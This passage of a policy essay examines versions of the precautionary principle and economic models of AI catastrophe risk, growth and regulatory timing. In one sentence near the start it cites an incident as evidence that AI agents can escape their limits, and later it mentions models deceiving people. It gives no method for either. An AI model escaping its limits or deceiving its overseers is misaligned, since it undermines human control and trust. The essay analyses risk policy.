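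The evidence condition is also harder to apply to future AI than to classic cases such as asbestos, which was already in use while its effects were uncertain. We also don't know whether the dangerous AI will exist, so a case for precaution needs evidence both that AI will become that capable and that it could then cause harm. The Hugging Face incident is evidence that agents can escape their limits, but not that AI will soon be ten times as capable.

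Turner and Hartzell distinguish four kinds of response: abstaining from an activity, making harm less likely, reducing the harm it does, and repairing damage afterwards. For AI, these could mean not building a system, testing it on an isolated network, preparing medical countermeasures against engineered viruses, and planning how to recover from an attack. They add that we have to understand the causes of the harm to choose the most effective precaution, and we may lack that knowledge. Slowing AI research, for example, reduces the danger only if people use the extra time to improve protection.

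### Precautions with risks of their own

Sunstein's main objection to strong versions is that they rule out both acting and not acting, because they require regulation of any possible risk, and regulation carries possible risks too. He finds weak versions trivial, because no reasonable person demands absolute proof before taking a precaution. Steel calls this pair of criticisms the dilemma objection.

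Project Syndicate's *Precautionary Absurdity* makes a similar argument about climate policy. Asteroids, pandemics, wars and volcanoes could each cause an unacceptable disaster, and nobody can afford to prevent them all regardless of cost. This is a good argument against a rule that ignores cost, but it doesn't apply to the Rio rule, which covers only cost-effective measures.

A common reply to Sunstein is that most versions of the principle apply only to severe harms, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. Another is to require a minimum of evidence. Steel thinks a fixed minimum isn't enough, because the evidence for the precaution's own side effects may meet it too. He also requires consistency, meaning that a version of the principle can't justify a measure that the same version would forbid. Among the measures that pass, he prefers the cheapest.

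Sunstein's strong version would forbid AI development because it might end in catastrophe, and would also forbid a national ban because that might leave a less careful country in the lead. If we instead require a credible mechanism and some direct evidence of irreversible harm, a national ban could still fail Steel's consistency test if there is equally good evidence that a rival would cause the same harm. A rule requiring companies to report how fast their research is progressing passes more easily, since it is hard to see how reporting would cause an irreversible catastrophe. An international pause is harder to classify. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse badly designed powers over AI research, for instance by slowing every company except one it favours.

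We can apply this test without putting a number on either risk, but we have to judge the threat and the precaution by the same standard of evidence.

The charge of triviality is weaker, because people have often used uncertainty as a reason to delay. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Steel also examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution and found that governments had often not regulated at all, or had taken mild, easily reversible steps, such as warning labels on products containing saccharin. This suggests that regulators have erred more often by waiting. But the lost benefits of products that nobody developed are hard to detect, and labelling a sweetener costs far less than restricting a technology with thousands of uses. The record therefore supports early, reversible steps on AI more than a long halt.

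### Keeping out far-fetched harms

Manson's criticism of the catastrophe principle resembles a well-known reply to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that the mere possibility of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The reply is that God might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, if the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies a precaution, the mere possibility that the precaution causes a catastrophe justifies not taking it.

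A usable rule therefore needs a minimum level of plausibility. The bioethicist David Resnik proposes that we should have scientific arguments that a threat is plausible before we act on it. We might ask whether the threat fits with what we know, whether anything similar has happened before, and how precisely anyone can describe it. Explosive growth passes this test, because growth has sped up before and economists can describe how AI might speed it up again. A forecast that technology will literally become infinite on a particular date fails the test.

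The limit is difficult to set. If it is too low, every imaginable disaster qualifies. Turner and Hartzell warn that setting it too high would stop the precautionary principle from applying when there is scientific uncertainty, which is the situation it was designed for.

Read instead draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein to argue that all inquiry takes some things for granted, such as that the Earth has existed for more than fifty years. He concludes that we needn't guard against threats that contradict these assumptions. This excludes absurd threats, but it doesn't help with speculative ones, because nothing we take for granted settles whether, for example, AI can speed up its own development tenfold.

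Resnik adds that a plausible threat can still be almost certain not to happen. If so, plausibility alone can't justify an expensive response. We have to judge at least roughly how likely the harm is, or accept that a well-described but remote danger can justify as strong a response as an imminent one.

Regulators sometimes avoid this judgement by using a cautious default. To set a safe human dose of a chemical, toxicologists usually divide the dose found acceptable in animals by 100. A government could similarly plan for AI using the shortest doubling time that the evidence reasonably allows. For METR's trend since 2023, it would plan for a doubling every 107 days until better data arrived. This would be a planning assumption, not a forecast. Like the factor of 100, it would add a margin of safety without giving a probability.

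### Guarding against the worst case

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower rule based on maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin needs no probabilities, but it can lead to absurd choices. Suppose option A is worth 7 in good conditions and 6 in bad ones, while option B is worth 15 and 5. Under maximin you choose A, because its worst outcome is 6 rather than 5. But if good conditions have a 99% chance, A is worth 6.99 on average and B is worth 14.90.

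Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he draws from the philosopher John Rawls:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities with any confidence.
- The people deciding care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes are realistic threats.

An intelligence explosion arguably meets the first condition and the last two. Whether the choice meets the second depends on the precaution. If every country stopped developing more capable AI, that might guarantee safety, but people would lose possible medical cures, which many of them care about a great deal. Reporting requirements would sacrifice little but wouldn't guarantee safety. Few real choices about AI seem to guarantee safety without sacrificing something people care about.

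Steel similarly objects that Gardiner's four conditions make the decision so easy that many other rules give the same answer, and therefore don't tell us what to do when safety is expensive or incomplete. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured our intuitions about the central cases, and denies that precautionary principles can be ranked from weak to strong. Gardiner could reply that his rule shows what people should argue about. He thinks disputes over climate policy are about whether the conditions hold, including which outcomes are unacceptable.

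Even people who want to do without probabilities disagree about which rule to use. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that iron acetate might save. The death of the lake counts as −12, and the harm that the iron does to animals drinking from it counts as −5:

| | Iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
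| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favors doing nothing, because its worst result is −12, while the worst result of adding iron is −17. Another rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one possible in the same circumstances. Adding iron can fall short of that best result by at most 5, while doing nothing can fall short by 7, so this rule favors adding iron. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret as a precautionary principle because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

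A pause in AI development has the same structure, since it could prevent a catastrophe, turn out to be unnecessary or fail. Maximin would reject any pause that has drawbacks and might fail completely, because the worst outcome is to suffer both those drawbacks and the catastrophe. Minimax regret would favour the pause if the catastrophe was bad enough. Neither rule uses the probability that the pause will work, which most people would want to know first.

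### Ruin and expected value

In 2014 the risk writer Nassim Taleb, with Rupert Read and others, argued for special rules where ruin is possible. Ruin is a loss that no later gain can make up for, such as extinction.

Suppose each round of a bet has a 90% chance of multiplying your money by 1.5 and a 10% chance of taking all of it. On average, a round increases your money by 35%. If you stake everything for 20 rounds, the average result is about 400 times what you started with, but the chance of having anything left is only $0.9^{20}$, or 12%. In general, if each exposure carries a probability $p$ of ruin, the chance of surviving $n$ of them is

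$$(1-p)^n$$

If the risk of ruin is 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37%. Over a long enough period, any constant risk makes ruin almost certain.

The bet shows that average winnings are a poor guide when you can lose everything. The argument uses a probability, so it doesn't show that we can do without them. People who value each extra dollar less as they get richer can also reject the bet by calculating its expected value to them. A small risk of ruin stays small if it is taken only once, as it would be if the arrival of very capable AI is a single event. But if each new model carries its own risk, the risks add up, and faster progress means more models per decade.

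Read also claims that a serious threat is more urgent when nobody can calculate it, because we don't know how bad it could get. For exponential growth, this is partly right. If we know that a technology will double four times, it will grow 16-fold. If it is equally likely to double once or seven times, the middle estimate is still four doublings, but average growth is 65-fold. If harm is proportional to capability, this uncertainty makes the expected harm about four times as large. But suppose the technology becomes dangerous once it has grown tenfold. Danger is then certain if we know it will double four times, but has only a 50% chance if it could double either once or seven times. Greater uncertainty can therefore strengthen or weaken the case for precaution, depending on where the danger starts.

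Read applies his argument to cases where the possible gain is relatively small and the possible loss is open-ended, and he sees continuing to burn fossil fuels as one of them. Many people who fear advanced AI also expect enormous benefits from it, so his argument doesn't apply to AI without a further reason to put the losses first.

In *Precautionary Principle vs. Expected Values*, Tomasik thinks we can justify much of this caution without a special rule. He rejects the popular idea that we should assume the worst until someone proves otherwise. He imagines two pesticides, each tested in one early study. Pesticide A looks likely to cause cancer, while B shows no sign of it. If regulators assume the worst about both, they will spend as much on controlling B as on A. Tomasik would rather give A a 90% chance of causing cancer and B a 40% chance. He admits such numbers are somewhat arbitrary,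 but finds it more arbitrary to treat both pesticides as certain to cause cancer.

Tomasik argues that for new and transformative technology, going slowly is justified on expected value alone. If the technology works, people can benefit from it for billions of years, so little is lost by a delay in comparison, while a mistake could do lasting damage. This argument depends on how much weight we give to future people. Someone who might die of a disease that AI could cure next year has a stronger reason to hurry. Tomasik also accepts a limit on caution, since less scrupulous developers might get ahead, but he would rather address that through agreements like those on arms control than by racing them.

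Hansson warns against treating real uncertainty as if it had the known odds of a casino game, which he calls the tuxedo fallacy. His warning is a fair objection to precise numbers, but not to Tomasik's comparison of the pesticides, where the ranking matters more than the exact figures.

Better probability estimates wouldn't necessarily remove the need for precaution. Some people avoid a gamble because they don't know the odds, and others because they give extra weight to the worst outcomes, even when they know the odds. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that giving extra weight to the worst outcomes is a better basis for the precautionary principle than disliking unknown odds. If so, a reliable forecast of AI progress would change how much precaution people should take, but they could still reasonably accept less risk than an expected-value calculation allows.

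### Who has to prove what?

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Wingspread rule would only require developers to meet an agreed standard of proof. Critics sometimes mistakenly take it to require proof that a technology is completely safe, which would stop almost all progress. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri argues for giving developers part of the burden of proof, because if a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for dangers. She suggests that people who want regulation provide some evidence of serious harm and that developers provide information about what they are doing. This seems well suited to AI, where companies hold most of the evidence and can redact it, as Anthropic did with METR's report.

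Fisher and Severini instead place a heavy burden of proof on people who predict that AI will transform society. They say that anyone who expects artificial general intelligence soon has to argue that intelligence needn't be biological, that we could recognise it, that history follows much the same process over the long term, and that technology will keep growing exponentially. Calling the transformation inevitable requires certainty about all of this, which they think is closer to faith than to science. They also warn that the belief can help bring the transformation about, because companies and states will race to be first if they expect the winner to gain a huge advantage.

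Chan and colleagues base their argument on the stakes. They call the evidence for an intelligence explosion preliminary and sometimes mixed, but they want governments to prepare now because an explosion would unfold faster than normal policymaking.

The two positions are largely compatible, because it can make sense to prepare for something we can't confidently predict. Someone can believe that nobody has shown an intelligence explosion to be coming and still think governments should demand the data that would reveal one. Fisher and Severini allow that weaker, probabilistic forecasts may be defensible. They also think that admitting uncertainty gives governments more room to shape the technology, and Chan and colleagues propose ways to do so. Claims about harm also require less proof, because a system that can design a deadly virus is dangerous whether or not it is truly intelligent.

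The race is harder to reconcile with calls for urgent preparation, because a government that hears that an intelligence explosion could bring a decisive military lead may respond by speeding up. Chan and colleagues warn that a rival might threaten or take pre-emptive action. They recommend that countries share information about incidents and develop ways to check that others are keeping agreements, which would make restraint less risky.

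Anyone who wants to halt AI research bears the heaviest burden of proof. They have to show that an intelligence explosion is plausible, that a halt would work, and that it would create smaller dangers than it prevents.

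## How much precaution does a given probability justify?

Anyone who accepts even a rough probability of harm can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let $p$ be the probability of the harm, $L$ the loss if it happens, $C$ the cost of the precaution, and $e$ its effectiveness, meaning the fraction of the danger that it removes. The precaution is worth taking when $peL$ is greater than $C$, or in other words when

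$$p > \frac{C}{eL}$$

Suppose a safety programme costs 1% of income and removes a fifth of the danger of a disaster that would halve income over the same period. The threshold is $0.01/(0.2 \times 0.5)$, or 10%. (These numbers are purely illustrative, as are those in the rest of this calculation.)

The programme's effectiveness matters as much as the probability, and people often know less about it. If the programme might remove anywhere from 5% to 35% of the danger, the threshold probability could be as high as 40% or as low as 6%.

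### What a growth forecast adds

Now suppose the disaster has a 20% chance of happening if growth becomes explosive and a 2% chance if growth stays steady. If $q$ is the chance of explosive growth, the overall risk is

$$p = 0.20q + 0.02(1-q) = 0.02 + 0.18q$$

A 5% chance of explosive growth gives an overall risk of 2.9%, which is too low to justify the programme. A 50% chance gives 11%, which is high enough. The programme is justified once $q$, the probability of explosive growth, reaches about 44%, so two forecasters who put $q$ at 50% and 90% have no reason to disagree about the programme.

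The 0.18 in the formula is the difference between the risks in the two worlds. If the technology were equally dangerous at either pace, the growth forecast would make no difference to the overall risk. The forecast also matters only for precautions within a certain range of costs:

| Cost of the programme, as a share of income | Risk needed to justify it | Chance of explosive growth needed |
|---|---|---|
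| 0.2% or less | 2% or less | None |
| 0.5% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 10% | 44% |
| 1.5% | 15% | 72% |
| More than 2% | More than 20% | Not worth it even at 100% |

A government can take the cheapest measures without first deciding whether technological growth will be exponential. These probably include incident reporting, better computer security and faster vaccine production, since ordinary hackers and natural epidemics are dangerous however fast technology grows.

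Faster growth can also make a precaution less effective, because the precaution may come too late. Suppose the programme takes years to set up, so that it removes a fifth of the danger under steady growth but only a twentieth under explosive growth. Even if explosive growth were certain, the programme would prevent an expected loss of only 0.5% of income at a cost of 1%, so a higher probability of explosive growth would not justify it.

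The simple formula gives every dollar the same value, but an extra dollar is worth more to people who have lost half their income. Economists describe this with a number called risk aversion, $\gamma$ (gamma). When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to a half if $\gamma$ is 1, a quarter if it is 2 and an eighth if it is 3. In the example, allowing for this lowers the 10% threshold to about 7% if $\gamma$ is 1 and about 5% if it is 2.

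### Growth against the risk of extinction

If the dangerous technology is also the source of growth, a high $\gamma$ strengthens the case for caution in another way, by making large gains in income worth less. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses this to ask how much extinction risk people should accept in exchange for faster growth. (He is the economist behind the standard equation for research.)

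In his simpler model, AI raises consumption by a rate $g$ for every year that people use it, but each year of use also carries a probability $\delta$ (delta) of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

$$\delta < \frac{g}{v}$$

where $v$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' choices about risk imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000, so $v$ is about 6. If AI raises consumption by 10% a year, the highest acceptable risk is 1.7% a year. With a risk of 2%, people should never start.

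With a risk of 1%, they should start, and $\gamma$ determines when they should stop. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra consumption, so $v$ rises. They should stop when it reaches 10:

| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | Rise in consumption by then | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55-fold | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57-fold | 4.5 | 4% |
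| 3 | 1.27-fold | 2.4 | 2% |

Jones calls the yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", so the table is useful mainly for showing how much $\gamma$ matters. The model also implies that rich and poor people should accept different levels of risk. If $\gamma$ is 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a risk of up to 4% a year, while someone who consumes twice the average should accept only 0.8%.

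In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when people first put the AI to use. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones calculates the highest one-off risk worth taking if AI raises growth to 10%, and if it makes consumption infinite immediately. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years:

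| Risk aversion ($\gamma$) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If $\gamma$ is above 1, there is a limit to how much good consumption can do, and 10% growth already brings people close to it. So for anyone with a $\gamma$ of 2 or 3, it hardly matters whether growth will be very fast or infinite. AI's effect on medicine matters much more, because longer lives don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

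Jones treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction. Many people think extinction is worse because it also prevents future generations from existing. Giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% for infinite consumption with a $\gamma$ of 2. But if AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. The model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer, which Jones acknowledges might be the best choice.

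Other assumptions can change the answer just as much. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses a risk aversion of 1.5 and assumes that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, but finds that AI is worth developing only if the one-off risk of extinction is below 0.28%. Jones's formula puts the cutoff at about 14% for the same growth and risk aversion. This fiftyfold difference is a good reason not to use either number as a legal limit.

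*The Economics of p(doom)* also estimates that, if nobody can stop AI development, avoiding the danger would be worth at least 10% of consumption every year, even at the low risk suggested by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which the paper puts at about 1%. But this estimate is for removing the danger completely, and a real safety programme might remove only a fraction of it and be worth correspondingly less.

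### When faster growth calls for slower adoption

In Jones's models, faster growth makes a risk more acceptable, though only slightly when $\gamma$ is high. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that faster growth can instead be a reason to adopt a new technology more slowly. In their model, the economy has many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will eventually prove disastrous, after 20 years on average. If it does, half the sectors that have switched cannot switch back.

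In this model, time passing without a disaster is enough to lower the chance that one is still to come, from 20% at the start to 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the sectors where it could do the least damage, and in the others as evidence of its safety improves.

Faster growth slows this down because a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. In a sector that can't switch back, the damage keeps growing with the technology, at a rate $g_N$. If people discount the future at a rate $\rho$ a year, the total is worth

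$$\frac{\text{first year's net loss}}{\rho - g_N}$$

Acemoglu and Lensman set $\rho$ at 4%. If the technology improves by 2.6% a year, the total loss is 71 times the first year's loss. At 3.8%, it is 500 times the first year's loss. Waiting sacrifices comparatively little, because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future. In their example, full adoption takes about 40 years on the best path at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one.

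The example exaggerates the effect, because 3.8% is so close to the discount rate. With a discount rate of 5%, the same change in growth would only double the loss, from 42 to 83 times the first year's. The model also doesn't apply to growth of 30% a year, since it works only if the growth rate is below the discount rate. The result reverses when the damage is smaller than the value of what the sector produces, in which case faster growth justifies faster adoption.

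In this model, people also learn just as much about the danger whether or not anyone uses the technology. But some dangers of AI may be discovered only through use, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that this could justify early experiments in a few sectors. Their case for regulation is more robust. Companies bear only part of the damage they might cause, so they adopt the technology too early, and sometimes first in the sectors where it could do the most harm. A government can improve on this by banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low and allowing it elsewhere.

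### When faster growth lowers the total risk

Some dangers, such as nuclear weapons, already exist, and stopping progress doesn't remove them. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) therefore examines how the speed of progress affects the chance that humanity ever suffers an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss.

In their basic model, each level of technology $A$ carries some yearly risk, $\delta(A)$. The total risk over time is

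$$X = \int \frac{\delta(A)}{dA/dt}\,dA$$

and the chance of survival is $e^{-X}$. Progress at twice the speed halves the time spent at each level, and so halves $X$. If humanity has to pass through a dangerous period with a risk of 0.2% a year, the total risk is 9.5% if the period lasts 50 years and 4.9% if it lasts 25. If progress stopped during that period, a catastrophe would eventually be certain.

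This helps only if the dangerous period ends. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that it could, for the same reason that richer people are more cautious in Jones's model. As extra consumption loses value, people will give up more of it for safety, so the yearly risk first rises and then falls. Humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if $\gamma$ is above 1, and none otherwise. In a simulation with a $\gamma$ of 1.5 and a current risk of 0.1% a year, the risk starts to fall in about 25 years, and humanity has a 65% chance of surviving in the long run. Jumping ahead ten years would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

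The argument is weaker if the danger comes from taking each new step. Suppose doubling the speed of progress multiplies the yearly risk by $2^\zeta$. The dangerous steps also take half as long, so the total risk is multiplied by $2^{\zeta-1}$. If $\zeta$ is 1, speed makes no difference. If $\zeta$ is 2, perhaps because people can't monitor two risky projects as well as one, doubling the speed doubles the total risk. With a good safety policy, faster progress is safer than slower progress under a wider range of conditions, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a bad enough policy could reverse their result.

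In a revised version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. They are writing about technology in general and don't object to regulating a particular dangerous technology. A government could slow research on engineered viruses while speeding up research on vaccines.

### Why the models disagree

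The three models give different advice mostly because they describe different dangers:

| Model | Where the danger comes from | What waiting does | Effect of faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | Using AI | Avoids the danger but gives up the benefits | Justifies more risk, but not much more if $\gamma$ is 2 or higher |
| Acemoglu and Lensman | Misuse of a technology that people can't abandon | Provides evidence about the danger | Slows the best rate of adoption if the damage is large |
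| Trammell and Aschenbrenner, basic model | Living with dangerous technology that already exists | Prolongs the danger | Shortens the dangerous period |

AI probably involves all three dangers, so we need to compare their sizes. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.1% a year, a ten-year pause at today's level of technology would add about one percentage point of risk from existing dangers. If AI's own risk is 10%, the pause lowers total risk as long as it brings AI's risk below about 9%. If AI's own risk is only 0.5%, the pause raises total risk even if it makes AI perfectly safe. So the more a pause reduces AI's risk, the weaker the argument from existing dangers against it.

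### Losses with no upper limit

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009, using climate change as his example, that a small chance of an extreme loss could outweigh everything else in a calculation like these. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a disaster halves consumption once, a 0.5% chance that it halves it twice, a 0.25% chance that it halves it three times, and so on without end. Each further halving is half as likely but, if $\gamma$ is 2, about twice as bad. Every possible disaster then adds about the same amount to the expected harm, so the total is infinite. Giving up almost everything to remove the risk would then seem worthwhile.

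Statisticians call probabilities that shrink this slowly a fat tail. If each further halving were only a quarter as likely as the one before, the total would be finite, and removing the risk would be worth about 2.6% of consumption. Exponential growth can produce a fat tail when nobody knows how long it will last. For example, if a harm doubles every year and its growth has an even chance of stopping each year, each extra doubling is half as likely as the one before.

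William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the result holds only under special conditions, including losses that can grow without limit. Removing the risk in the example is worth about 11% of consumption if consumption can't fall below about 1% of today's level, and about 28% if the limit is a millionth of today's level. Weitzman accepted that there has to be some limit, but the amount worth paying depends heavily on where we put it. Jones avoids the problem by giving extinction a finite cost, the value of the lives it would end or prevent.

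Robert Pindyck added that once losses have a limit, a fat tail isn't necessarily more alarming than a thin one. A 12% chance of losing half of consumption, with no chance of anything worse, would also justify paying 11%. This seems the more useful lesson for AI, because someone who thinks a disaster has a 12% chance can justify strong precautions without arguing about extreme possibilities. A case that relies entirely on those possibilities requires defending a guess about how bad things could get.

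### What a delay costs

A precaution that delays a useful technology also delays its benefits, which are larger when expected growth is faster. If AI would raise economic growth from 3% to 30% a year, a one-year delay would leave output about a fifth lower in every year of the boom. The loss in well-being would be smaller than that if $\gamma$ is high.

Lives lost during a delay are harder to dismiss. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from the roughly 170,000 deaths that occur every day, many of which a superintelligent AI might be able to prevent. That is 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. If AI would prevent all these deaths, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points to save lives on balance. If AI would prevent a tenth of them, the threshold would be only about 0.08 points.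 These figures count only people alive today, so anyone who also cares about future generations should accept a longer delay.

Bostrom counts only existing people too. In his simplest model, people would live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill them, because medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average.

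This threshold depends on remarkable medical progress and on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33%. If superintelligence would add the full 1,360 years but people discount the future by 3% a year, the threshold falls to about 44%. An average also doesn't show how unequal the outcomes are, since at the 97% threshold nearly everyone has a 3% chance of surviving until next year.

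Bostrom finds that if safety research gradually reduces the danger, it is often better to wait than to launch AI immediately, though usually for less than ten years. The best wait is short if safety research is very fast, because AI soon becomes safe enough, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that deciding on the best timeline overall would require considerations he left out, including the aim of minimising existential risk.

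Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, quantifies a much shorter delay. His model covers the period from AI that fully automates programming to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. He assumes, following the AI Futures Project, that this period lasts 18 months at full speed, that it carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped.

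In the plan he examines, the leading company spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled by then, development takes only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, even if safety research is about 30% less productive than Gan's central assumption. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, a pause of seven and a half months is enough to keep the danger within the same monthly limit, and customers lose 4.1%.

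The assumed risk of 75% is far above the median estimates of 5% to 10% that AI researchers give in surveys Gan cites. If the risk at full speed were 10% and the plan reduced it in proportion, it would fall to less than 1%. The plan would then be justified if a catastrophe, meaning a permanent loss of human control, were at least 1.4 times as bad as losing five years of AI services.

Gan's weakest assumption is that a month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of all later danger. He derived this figure from the AI Futures Project's judgements, and he notes that nobody has measured it. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, keeping the danger below his limit requires a delay of more than a year.

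The limit of a year comes from the rival, which could overtake the company while it waits. Suppose a careful developer has a 10% risk of causing a catastrophe and a less careful rival has a 30% risk. If a pause halves the careful developer's risk but gives the rival a probability $x$ of getting there first, the overall risk is

$$0.05(1-x) + 0.30x$$

This is below the original 10% only if $x$ is less than 20%.

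Explosive growth would make such a race more dangerous. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a company that is one year behind stays about one year behind if progress is steady. If progress suddenly accelerates, the first company to benefit could gain a lead equivalent to many years. A company that paused briefly on its own could then fall behind by much more than the length of its pause. An agreement that slows both companies equally would avoid this problem, so it can be worth making even when neither should pause alone.

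## Should one act early or wait for evidence?

A precaution can be worth its cost and still come too late. Suppose a response takes $L$ months from the decision until it works, and the technology doubles every $D$ months. The technology doubles $L/D$ times in between, so the decision has to come by the time it reaches this fraction of the dangerous level:

$$2^{-L/D}$$

| Time the response takes | Doubling every 12 months | Every 7 months | Every 4 months |
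|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| 12 months | 50% | 30% | 13% |
| 24 months | 25% | 9% | 1.6% |

A government that needs two years to respond must therefore act at a quarter of the dangerous level if the doubling time is a year, at about 1/11 if it is seven months, and at 1/64 if it is four months. Suppose, for illustration, that AI became dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours. The government would then have to act at 40 hours, about 15 hours or 2.5 hours, respectively. METR's estimates passed 2.5 hours with GPT-5 in 2025 and 15 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

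If a government plans for too long a doubling time, its response will come too late. Suppose it assumes seven months and the true figure is four, so that the danger arrives after 14 months. By the time a response planned around the seven-month figure is ready, the technology is at about six times the dangerous level.

Acting this early means acting before the data can show whether the response will be needed. Suppose growth follows an S-curve that levels off at half the dangerous level, so no response is necessary. At 1/64 of the dangerous level, it has reached only 3% of its ceiling, and its growth rate is still 97% of the initial rate.

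*Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) simulated the first wave county by county, then introduced the same control measures earlier. In the simulation, acting one week earlier prevented more than half of the cases and about half of the deaths reported by 3 May. A simpler calculation, in which cases double every three days everywhere, gives a larger, fivefold reduction in cases. The simulation assumes that people would have complied just as well when the outbreak was smaller.

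Governments could close schools within days, but few can regulate a new technology that fast. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that policymaking "was built for a slower world".

### When waiting pays

The economic case for waiting is based on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that option value can be a reason to delay an irreversible development, such as flooding a valley, even when the development looks worthwhile on average.

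Suppose a technology has an 80% chance of being safe and bringing benefits of 10 a year, and a 20% chance of doing harm of 30 a year. People will use it for two years at most, and after one year they will know whether it is safe. If they can't stop once they start, starting now is worth 2 a year on average, or 4 in total. Waiting a year and starting only if the technology is safe is worth 8 on average. But if they can stop at any time, starting now is worth 10, because they gain 2 in the first year and 8 in the second. In this example, then, waiting is better only if they can't stop.

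The same reasoning applies to regulation, which can also be hard to undo. Take a technology with a 30% chance of doing damage of 10 a year for two years, where again one year's experience reveals the truth. A rule would prevent the damage. It costs either 5 at the outset, which nobody can recover, or 2.5 for each year it is in force. These are the average gains compared with never regulating:

| Cost of the rule | Can a later rule stop the damage? | Regulate now | Wait a year |
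|---|---|---|---|
| 5, not recoverable | Yes | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2.5 a year, until repealed | Yes | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 5, not recoverable | No | 1 | 0 |
| 2.5 a year, until repealed | No | 2.75 | 0 |

Delaying the rule is better only in the first row, because there the rule does permanent harm and the damage it would prevent is reversible. A reporting requirement that a legislature can repeal belongs in the second or fourth row. A ban that permanently drives researchers and factories abroad is closer to the first or third, depending on whether the damage is permanent.

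Fast growth alone doesn't change the choice in the first row. If the damage would be 20 in the second year instead of 10, regulating now is worth 4 and waiting is worth 4.5. Waiting is still better because a rule made after one year prevents all of the second year's damage, however large. Growth becomes a reason to act early when the rule takes time to work or the damage can't be reversed.

Even the prospect of better science can count against early prevention. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility*, studied a harm that accumulates with consumption, as pollution does. People who expect to learn more can adjust their consumption later, which makes consuming now less risky. In the standard case, expected learning justifies cutting consumption today only if risk aversion, the $\gamma$ of the cost-benefit models, is below 1. Many economists prefer higher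 values. Irreversible harm is a separate reason for restraint, which can then conflict with the effect of expected learning.

Waiting also has little value if nobody learns anything in the meantime. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, uses this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to explain why he now wants to slow AI down but thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense. He says the models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently or deceive people, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good reason to delay when researchers can learn the most, but by then it may be too late for a slow response to work.

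### Easy to control or easy to understand

David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, so much of the economy depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended decisions that people can correct cheaply and technologies whose faults show up quickly, because he didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem.

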